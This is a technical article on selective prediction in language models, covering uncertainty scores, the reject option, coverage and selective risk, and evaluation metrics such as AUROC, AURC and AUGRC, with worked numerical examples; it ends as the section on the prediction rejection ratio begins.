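# Selective prediction and abstention in language models: uncertainty scores, correctness labels and automated judges

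## What selective prediction is and how it is evaluated

Selective prediction is a way to make a model more reliable by letting it answer only some questions. For each question, the system computes an uncertainty score, which should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong, and withholds the answer if the score is too high. Users get fewer answers, but a larger share of them are right if wrong answers tend to get higher scores. The idea comes from 1950s machines that read printed characters on cheques. Researchers now apply it to language models, which often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

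One line of code is enough to make a model abstain based on an uncertainty score. But to evaluate the score, we have to label every answer as right or wrong, and these labels are often mistaken when the answers are free text.

### How a language model writes an answer

The language models in question are autoregressive: they write an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes in the question and whatever text it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A decoding procedure then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

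$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer.

No step in this generation cycle checks the answer against the facts. Suppose the question asks for the birth year of a minor painter. The network must assign probabilities to possible next tokens whether or not the painter appeared in its training data, the decoding procedure must pick one, and almost any four digits will complete a grammatical sentence. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) use "confabulation" for text that has no support in the training data or the prompt, and note that the expressiveness of language makes the missing knowledge hard to spot.

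A model's answer doesn't show how the model distributed probability over the possible answers. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* that two distributions can share the same most likely answer even though one puts nearly all its probability there and the other scatters it over many alternatives. Many uncertainty scores are designed to measure that difference. Baan and colleagues find it "not obvious" that the difference should track error, because the distribution doesn't account for uncertainty about the model's design or about how well training set its parameters.

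Some language models are poor at judging when to decline a question, but they can learn to do it better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) had models choose, before attempting a question, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. On mathematics, four Qwen3 models (open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters) scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on macro F1, a measure on which 1 means that every choice was right. Three of the four chose one option so often that the researchers could not compute their second measure. Reinforcement learning on this one decision raised the macro F1 scores to between 0.75 and 0.80.

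### Scores, thresholds, coverage and risk

An uncertainty score is a number computed for a question or an answer, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual decision rule, in which the system answers if the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Some researchers instead use a confidence score, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) do so in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, where the system abstains when the score falls below the threshold. A model can also abstain by writing that it does not know.

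Two quantities describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those given. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes both as plain counts, with $C$ correct answers, $E$ wrong ones and $N$ questions in all:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{Selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

A system that always abstains has zero coverage and no defined risk, since it has given no answers to take a share of.

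A small example makes the trade concrete. A model has answered ten questions, and somebody who knows the truth has marked every answer, R for right and W for wrong. In order of rising uncertainty, the marks run:

R R R W R R W R W W

Moving the threshold up lets in one more answer at a time, from the left.

| Answers given | Mark of the last one | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
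| 1 | R | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | R | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | R | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | W | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | R | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | R | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | W | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | R | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | W | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | W | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The system gets 40% of its answers wrong if it answers all ten questions, and 20% wrong if it answers only the five it is least uncertain about. To halve its error rate this way, it withholds five answers, including two correct ones (the sixth and eighth in the row).

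Answering fewer questions does not always lower the risk. Going from six answers to four raises it from 17% to 25%, because the two dropped answers are both right and the wrong answer in fourth place remains. Zhou and colleagues write that rejecting more examples reduces selective risk, which is the tendency one expects from a decent score, but it does not hold for every score on every set of questions.

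Performance depends on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) puts it. The sizes of the scores don't matter, because multiplying all ten by a hundred and moving the threshold to match would withhold the same answers. A perfect score would rank the six right answers first and allow 60% coverage with no errors. A score unrelated to correctness would have an expected risk of 40% at any threshold. Reversing the original ranking would make three of the first five answers wrong, which is a higher risk than the 40% from answering everything.

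Real differences between scores can be nearly as large. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares scores on small language models, including Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At 80% coverage, the error was 36.9% with a score based on the average log-likelihood of the answer, and 27.1% with a score that came from having the same model check its answer. If a user will accept 10% errors, the system can answer less than 1% of the questions with the first score and 46% with the second. On TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, self-checking helped much less. It reduced the error at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a score based on the summed log-likelihood reduced it to 37.5%. The best score can therefore differ between datasets, which is one reason evaluation takes up so much of this literature.

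### The reject option

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic theory in papers from 1957 and 1970, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow first considered a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn print and electrical noise make some signals ambiguous, so Chow gave the machine a rejection channel in addition to the channels for individual characters, and a rejected document could go to a person. He assigned a loss to each outcome, with the highest for a misreading, a lower one for a rejection and the lowest for a correct reading.

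The 1970 paper turns this into a simple rule, which computes the probability of each class given the observed pattern and rejects the pattern when the highest probability is below $1 - t$. With $t = 0.1$, the machine reads only the characters it can identify with a probability of at least 90%. The constant $t$ is also an upper bound on the overall error rate.

Chow noted that rejection prevents some errors but also discards some patterns that the machine would have classified correctly, so the exchange of errors for rejects is "seldom one for one". In one of Chow's worked examples, two classes are equally common. Measurements of the first are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of the second between 0.5 and 2.5, so the two overlap between 0.5 and 1. A machine that classifies every pattern assigns those in the overlap to the first class and misclassifies one in eight of all patterns.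 Rejecting the overlap eliminates these errors, but it means rejecting three patterns in eight, two thirds of which the machine would have classified correctly.

There is a further result in the 1970 paper that bears directly on language models, mostly because it does not carry over to them. If the probabilities in the rule are the true ones, the error rate follows from the rejection rate alone:

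$$E(t) = -\int_{0}^{t} s \, dR(s)$$

$R(s)$ is the share of patterns rejected at threshold constant $s$. Lowering the constant slightly from $s$ makes the machine reject additional patterns whose probability of error is about $s$, so each removes about $s$ errors from the total. Adding up these contributions gives the error rate without anyone having to identify errors. Chow recommended this method because identifying errors usually required human inspection, whereas the machine could count its own rejects.

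The current vocabulary comes mainly from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option, and described a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that makes a prediction and one that determines whether to accept it. They defined coverage as the average value of the second function and risk as the average loss on the accepted cases, and called the relation between the two the risk-coverage trade-off.

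A system can reach zero risk by rejecting every case, so El-Yaniv and Wiener asked when it can guarantee zero risk and still answer a useful share of cases. They assumed a noise-free setting, in which at least one candidate rule labels every case correctly. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the best strategy is to keep all the rules that fit the training examples and answer only where they all agree. The share of rejected cases then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If there are infinitely many candidates, no such guarantee holds in general, and for linear classifiers an unlucky distribution of cases can force the system to reject everything. They note that their optimal strategy does not threshold a confidence value, which they call the commonly used heuristic.

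Researchers still use the heuristic for language models. It is hard to see an alternative, since nobody can list the rules compatible with a language model's training data, and questions in ordinary language are not noise-free.

Chow's approach assigns a penalty to each error and each rejection. The bounded-improvement model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls it, instead maximizes coverage subject to an upper limit on selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea of a set risk limit to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The user chooses the limit, and their method builds a classifier on top of a trained network that rejects enough images to keep the risk within that limit with high probability. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the same set-up for questions instead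 of images and chooses the threshold on held-out questions.

### Why evaluators need marked answers

The ten-answer example assumed that each answer was already marked R or W. Evaluators need these marks because they can't compare each uncertainty score directly with the value it ought to have. No dataset records how uncertain a model ought to be. A question-answering dataset contains questions and, for each, a reference answer that counts as correct. Adding a proper level of uncertainty for each question wouldn't be useful, because that level differs from model to model. The answer to a question may appear a thousand times in one model's training data and never in another's.

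Yang and colleagues came about as close as anyone to producing such a record, but they still built it by marking individual answers right or wrong. They sampled five answers to each question from the model under study, checked each one, and combined the results into a single label for whether the model could solve the question. They required one correct answer in five for mathematics, but three for multiple-choice science, where guessing often succeeds. A question that a model gets right once in five tries therefore counts as solvable under the first rule but not the second. Training changed what the models could do, so the researchers had to sample again afterwards to update the labels.

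Chow's integral would remove the need to mark answers, but only if the true probabilities were known. A language model provides only its own estimates, and the evaluation tests whether those estimates can be trusted.

So evaluators go about it indirectly. A good score should be high on wrong answers and low on right ones, and they measure how far this holds over many questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues give the general form:

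$$\xi = \mathrm{Cor}\Big[\big(\hat{u}(x_i)\big)_{i=1}^{N},\ \big(\neg c(y'_i, y_i, x_i)\big)_{i=1}^{N}\Big]$$

The index $i$ runs over $N$ questions. For question $x_i$, the model has generated the answer $y'_i$, and the dataset holds the reference answer $y_i$. The correctness function $c$ takes all three and returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sign $\neg$ swaps these values, so negated correctness is 1 for a wrong answer. $\hat{u}(x_i)$ is the uncertainty score, and $\mathrm{Cor}$ measures the correlation between the uncertainty scores and the negated correctness labels. The original formula also includes the parameters of the model, the score and the correctness function. In the example, $N$ is 10 and the negated labels, in order of increasing uncertainty score, are 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1.

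An evaluation of selective prediction has four parts that a researcher has to choose: the answer, the score, the label and the statistic.

A study of selective prediction evaluates an uncertainty score using answers that are judged for correctness. These answers depend on the model and the decoding procedure, so two studies of the same score on the same questions may use different answers.

The statistic combines the uncertainty scores and correctness labels into one number. Ielanskyi and colleagues do not assume that risk rises linearly with the uncertainty score, so they use rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores. This suits how the scores will be used, since a threshold rule also depends only on their order. The usual choice is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

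The remaining component is the correctness label. Of the fourteen earlier evaluations that Ielanskyi and colleagues list, eleven used question answering, partly because it bears on factual accuracy and requires relatively little of the model. Only two of the fourteen relied on human marking alone. The others marked answers automatically, using word overlap with the reference, a trained similarity measure, or a language model as judge. All of these methods make mistakes, and the result $\xi$ depends on the labels as much as on the scores. If a correctness function wrongly marked the fourth answer in the example as right, the measured risk among the five least uncertain answers would drop from 20% to zero, even though the model, answers and scores were unchanged.

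## How uncertainty scores are computed

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than ninety methods for computing uncertainty scores. Most common methods use the probabilities of the tokens in one answer, the differences between several answers to the same question, the model's own assessment of its answer, or the activations inside the network. The choice of method determines what access to the model a user needs, how much extra computation the score requires, and whether the score describes the answer the user sees or the whole range of answers the model might have given.

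| Score | What it needs | Extra work per question | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sequence probability, perplexity | Probability of each token in the answer | None | One answer |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of all possible tokens at each step | Almost none | One answer and the alternatives along the way |
| Predictive entropy | Several sampled answers with their probabilities | One generation per sample | The distribution over wordings |
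| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers and a way to compare meanings | One generation per sample, plus the comparisons | The distribution over meanings |
| P(True) | The answer and the probability of the word "True" | One short call | One answer |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one short call | One answer |
| Probe | Hidden states and a labelled training set | Almost none after training | One answer, or only the question |

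### Token probabilities

The scores that need the least compute reuse the token probabilities from generating the answer. Negative sequence probability, $-p(y \mid x)$, is the negative of their product, so it is higher for less probable answers.

This score penalises longer answers because each token probability in the product is below 1. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and a twenty-token answer has a probability of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. The longer answer gets a higher uncertainty score even though every token had the same probability.

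Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$\text{PPL}(y, x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.11 at any length. But averaging can also make the score depend on length. Suppose a model answers a question about a painter's birth year and gives the token with the year a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The perplexity is 1.28 if the answer has five tokens and 1.07 if it has twenty. The longer answer gets a less uncertain score only because it has more high-probability tokens, even though the model is equally unsure of the year in both cases.

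Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested four small models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* and found that some scores rise with answer length and others fall. This can distort a comparison if the marking method also depends on length. Normalising for length doesn't always improve a score. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.796 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.752 for perplexity, which is length-normalised. Perplexity also had a lower AUROC in the three other test settings.

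Both scores look only at the tokens that the model chose. Mean token entropy also takes in the alternatives:

$$\text{MTE}(y, x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \log p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum in $H_t$ runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads out. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when one other token has the remaining half, and 2.65 nats when fifty other tokens have 0.01 each. The step contributes the same amount to perplexity in both cases, because perplexity uses only the chosen token's probability.

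A weakness of all these scores is that they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The model splits its probability among the three sentences even if it is certain of the city.

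For short answers, the first token alone can provide a useful confidence score. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests such a score on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the trivia datasets PopQA and TriviaQA. The score's average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a score based on whether several sampled answers agree in meaning. This may work because the first token of a short factual answer often determines which person or place the answer will name. The first token would be much less informative for a long answer that opens with "The".

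### Several answers to the same question

The entropy of the model's whole distribution over answers would be a natural measure of its uncertainty:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, as Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, explain, because it requires running the model on every possible sequence. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five tokens. They therefore estimate it from $S$ sampled answers $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$, where $T_s$ is the length of sample $s$:

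$$\hat{H}(x) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{T_s} \log p(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

This is length-normalised predictive entropy. Malinin and Gales divide by length because distributions over longer sequences can have higher entropy. They also give a variant that averages the full token entropies $H_t$ along each sample, which may give steadier estimates when there are few samples. Santilli and colleagues use a "naive entropy" that sums $-p \log p$ over the samples. This effectively counts the probabilities twice, since the model already produces likelier answers more often.

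Predictive entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to address this. Their method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

The grouping usually relies on entailment: one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A separate, smaller language model checks each pair of answers in both directions, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in March 1912" entails "She was born in 1912", but not the other way round, so these two would stay apart. With groups $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the score is

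$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x) \log p(c_k \mid x)$$

Suppose that ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. If we estimate the probability of each group by its share of the samples, semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

The score would be 0 if all ten samples had the same meaning and 2.30 if no two did. This counting version needs only the text of the answers. The other common version adds up the sequence probabilities of the different answers in each group, so it needs token probabilities, which can reintroduce the length effect. Using ten samples requires about ten extra generations and up to 90 entailment checks, two for each of the 45 pairs.

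Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so it is 0.80 whichever of the ten answers the system shows, even the one that no other sample agreed with. To score a particular answer, a system can use the share of samples in that answer's group, which is 0.7 for the largest group and 0.1 for the answer that no other sample agreed with. Researchers call this kind of agreement self-consistency.

Other sampling scores use degrees of similarity instead of grouping the samples. Deg is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of samples, counting each sample's pair with itself. EigV is roughly a continuous count of the groups, computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. If similarity can only be 0 or 1, the example above has a Deg of 0.46 and an EigV of 3.

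A score based on agreement between samples cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and sampled three additional answers to each. All the samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

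### The model's verdict on its own answer

To compute P(True), a researcher shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability that the next token is "True". The uncertainty score is one minus this probability. Variants such as " True" with a leading space and "TRUE" in capitals can be separate tokens, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds up their probabilities. This self-check reduced errors much more on ARC-Challenge than on TruthfulQA.

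Verbalised confidence is simpler still, since the model states its confidence as a number, for example between 0 and 100. It works with any model that returns text, including those whose providers hide the token probabilities.

Small models often give nearly the same confidence score every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave the highest possible confidence on 97.7% of the questions, although only 57% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its token probabilities. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports a similar AUROC of 0.57 for self-reported scores. A cut-off of 0.5 accepted practically every right answer, but 18% of the accepted answers were wrong.

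Meyer and colleagues got a very different result. After they corrected errors in the benchmark, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for sample agreement. With only nine and eight wrong answers to detect, these figures could easily shift on another hundred questions, but the gap is large. The models' stated confidence also depended on the prompt. Equivalent prompts about the same fixed answers changed 4% to 9% of the decisions at a confidence threshold of 0.8.

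### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from a hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the network computes at some layer for some token. The usual choice is logistic regression. If $h$ is the hidden state, the uncertainty score is

$$\hat{u} = 1 - \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$ comes as close as possible to the correctness labels of a set of past answers.

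A probe's score depends on which token's hidden state it reads. Santilli and colleagues use the last token of the answer, so the probe scores that answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* takes the hidden state from the prompt, so the score can't depend on which answer the model then writes. The choice of layer also affects AUROC. For Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports 0.619 with the first layer and 0.837 with a middle one, both at the last answer token.

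A trained probe takes little compute to run, but it can learn errors from its training labels. Santilli and colleagues trained one version on labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and another on labels based on ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the generated answer in the same order. They counted an answer as correct if its recall was at least 0.5. If the reference is "Vincent van Gogh", the wrong answer "Theo van Gogh" contains two of the three words and is labelled correct. Training then rewards the probe for assigning low uncertainty to that answer.

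Random mistakes in the labels mostly add noise to what a probe learns, but systematic mistakes bias its scores. For example, if the grading method tends to reject correct but wordy answers, the probe that best fits the labels will treat wordiness as a sign of error.

Training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state requires no correctness labels. The trained probe also makes it unnecessary to sample several answers when the system is in use, but it has the same weaknesses as semantic entropy, including low uncertainty scores for errors that the model repeats across samples.

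### Does alignment training make samples too alike?

Sampling-based scores need a model's answers to vary when it is uncertain. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to give varied answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* lists eight studies from 2022 to 2025 that found less diverse output after alignment training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) adds that the answers become more alike in meaning, and that this can get worse in larger models.

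To measure how often this disables semantic entropy, Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. They made up 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the aligned version. The share was much lower for other aligned models: 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 4.0% for Zephyr-7B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3-8B.

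Zephyr's developers published the model at each stage of training, which helps locate the cause. With the base model, no question had all its answers in a single group. The share of questions that did rose to 1.5% after training on example answers and to 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how one groups the answers. Liu's main method puts two answers together if they share at least 40% of their two-character sequences. This measures wording more than meaning, and would usually merge two sentences that differ only in a birth year. It put all the answers to a question in one group for 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, while a method that compares numerical representations of the answers did so for 79%. Two-way entailment, the usual method for semantic entropy, did so for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions. Its error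 is to separate answers that agree. For example, ten answers may all say that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, but add different details and so fail to entail each other. Grouping also depends on answer length. When Liu raised the limit on answers from 40 to 200 tokens, the share of questions with a single group under the main method fell from 32% to 8% on a set of 50 questions.

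The 40% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often semantic entropy fails. Uniform samples don't fully explain the poor results on TruthfulQA. With entailment grouping, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51 on the 200 questions, even though the sampled answers fell into several groups for more than 90% of them. Mean token entropy reached only 0.599 on the full set. Both figures depend on labels from a small judge, LLaMA-3.2-3B, which agreed only moderately with the dataset's own answers.

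Semantic entropy did better on TriviaQA. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 for three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with answers judged against reference answers. For one of these models, Qwen3-4B, many right and wrong answers still had zero entropy, so the score could not separate them. A probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on that model (0.888 against 0.844) but a lower one on Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884).

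Alignment training also affects whether agreement among samples can serve as a probability. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, had a strong language model reduce each to a short canonical answer, and took the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Where 70% of the samples agreed, the answer was right about 70% of the time. They argue that pre-training penalises any mismatch between confidence and accuracy. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples agreed, it could predict its training text better by giving the favoured answer less probability, and pre-training tends to find such easy improvements. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, and it broke the calibration. A badly calibrated score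 can still be useful for abstention if it ranks answers well.

I think the sensible reading is that sampling still works on many aligned models, but not on all of them.

### How the families rank

In one of the broadest recent comparisons, Ou and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty scores on models answering trivia, grade-school mathematics and programming questions without step-by-step reasoning. They averaged each score's rank over seven measures and four small models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3.2. Deg and EigV ranked highest, followed by sequence probability and then by scores based on the model's self-assessment.

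These average ranks combine very different results. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC was 0.70 for Deg, EigV and semantic entropy, and 0.71 for perplexity, which needs no extra samples. On the mathematics problems, the same model got nearly everything wrong, and 14 of the 16 scores did worse than chance. An average that includes such a case is a poor guide to which score to use on a model that can do the task.

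Which score performs best also depends on the test. In *Why Don't You Know?*, three different scores ranked first across four settings on the same Llama model. Semantic density, which measures how close the samples are in meaning to the answer being scored, was best in the basic setting, at 0.872. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions and found that self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, but verbalised confidence gave the best trade-off between risk and coverage. These differences were within the margin of error.

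The effect of model size on each family of scores is more consistent. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares scores on twelve models that handle both images and text, and finds that self-evaluation improves with scale while sampling does not. Ou and colleagues found that verbalised confidence and P(True) performed about 10% better on the larger model in each model family. Rankings from small models may therefore understate how well scores that rely on a model's own verdict work on larger models.

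*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including much larger ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. Each generated task had exactly one right output, so answers could be labeled by plain string comparison. Reasoning improved the models' accuracy but worsened their confidence rankings. The rankings were also much less reliable for the smallest parts of an answer, such as a single entry in a matrix, than for whole lines.

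## How scores are compared with right and wrong answers

Most comparisons of uncertainty scores use AUROC, but several other statistics also combine a list of scores and a list of correctness labels into one number. The choice of statistic can change which of two scores ranks as better. One of these statistics is the prediction rejection ratio, a name researchers use for calculations that give different values.

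### AUROC as a count of pairs

To compute AUROC, take every pair that consists of one right and one wrong answer, and count the pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \mathbb{1}[u_j > u_i]$$

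$R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $N_R$ and $N_W$ are their sizes. The last term is 1 if wrong answer $j$ has a higher score than right answer $i$, and 0 otherwise. Evaluators usually pair answers across questions, but some pair the parts of a single long answer.

In the ten-answer example, the marks in order of rising uncertainty were R R R W R R W R W W. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Three right answers come before the wrong one in fourth place, five before the one in seventh place, and all six before each of the last two. The right answer therefore has the lower uncertainty in 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 pairs, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

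The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At each threshold, the curve plots the share of wrong answers that the system withholds against the share of right answers that it withholds. In the example, withholding the two most uncertain answers removes half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, so the curve starts by rising vertically. The area under the curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

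The formula above gives no credit for tied pairs, so it gives 0 for a score that has the same value for every answer. The usual convention counts a tie as half a pair, which gives 0.5 for such a score. The choice between them matters most for verbalised confidence, where ties are common.

AUROC does not measure how many answers are wrong. A model with 60% accuracy and one with 95% can both have an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC also does not depend on the threshold that a system will actually use. The ranking R R W R R R R W W W has 20 correctly ordered pairs, the same as the original ranking, but at 30% coverage its selective risk is 33%, while the original has no errors. At 70% coverage its risk is 14%, compared with 29% for the original.

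### The risk-coverage curve and AURC

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. In the original example, the risk stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% when the system gives its first wrong answer, falls to 17% at 60% coverage and then rises unevenly to 40% at full coverage. Every score gives the same risk at full coverage, because the system answers every question.

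AURC is the area under this curve. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* computes it as the average selective risk over all coverage levels:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{Risk}\Big(\frac{k}{N}\Big)$$

The ten risks in the example average 0.19, where lower is better. A perfect score would average 0.11 and a random one 0.40, the model's overall error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as the expected risk of a system whose target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. Nobody chooses coverage that way in practice, and AURC gives 10% coverage as much weight as 90%.

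Some papers use accuracy instead of error and call the area AURAC or AUARC. It equals one minus AURC, so it is 0.81 here. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) compares this figure with the model's original accuracy. The comparison is needed because a model that is right 95% of the time gets about 0.95 even if its uncertainty scores are random.

An error that the model is confident about counts far more towards AURC than one at the uncertain end. Zhou and colleagues show this by rewriting AURC as a weighted sum of errors. If a wrong answer is in place $k$, counting from the least uncertain, its contribution is

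$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=k}^{N} \frac{1}{j}$$

because it adds to the risk at every coverage from $k$ answers upwards, and at each of these it is one of $j$ answers given. The error in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the 0.189 in the example, and the one in tenth place 0.010. Among 1,000 answers, a wrong one in first place weighs about 7.5 times as much as the average over all places.

### Errors as a share of all questions: AUGRC

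In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) attribute this heavy weight to selective risk being calculated as a share of the answers given. If a system has given only one answer and it is wrong, the risk is 100%. They instead propose generalised risk, which divides the number of wrong answers given by the total number of questions. In the example, generalised risk is 0, 0, 0, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 40% as coverage rises.

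AUGRC is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Joining the ten points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.12. Averaged over all thresholds, the system would therefore give a wrong answer to 12% of the questions it receives. Traub and colleagues also derive AUGRC from AUROC and accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

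For the example, this is $\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.6 \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4^2 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12$. The first term comes from pairs of right and wrong answers that the score puts in the wrong order, and a score that ordered every pair correctly would make it zero. The second term depends only on accuracy, so no score can bring this model below 0.08. A random score would give 0.20.

The weight of an error now decreases linearly from first place to last. Among 1,000 answers, a wrong answer in first place has about twice the average weight, instead of 7.5 times.

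Because AUGRC includes accuracy, it is a poor measure of the uncertainty score alone. A model with 90% accuracy and a random score gets an AUGRC of 0.05, which is better than the 0.08 of a model with 60% accuracy and a perfect score. Traub and colleagues want accuracy to count because they evaluate the whole system, which is reasonable for a user choosing between systems. A researcher testing a new uncertainty score needs to hold the model and its answers fixed.

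### PRR and its two versions

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) rates an uncertainty score on a scale where 0 means random and 1 means perfect. A negative value means the score tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

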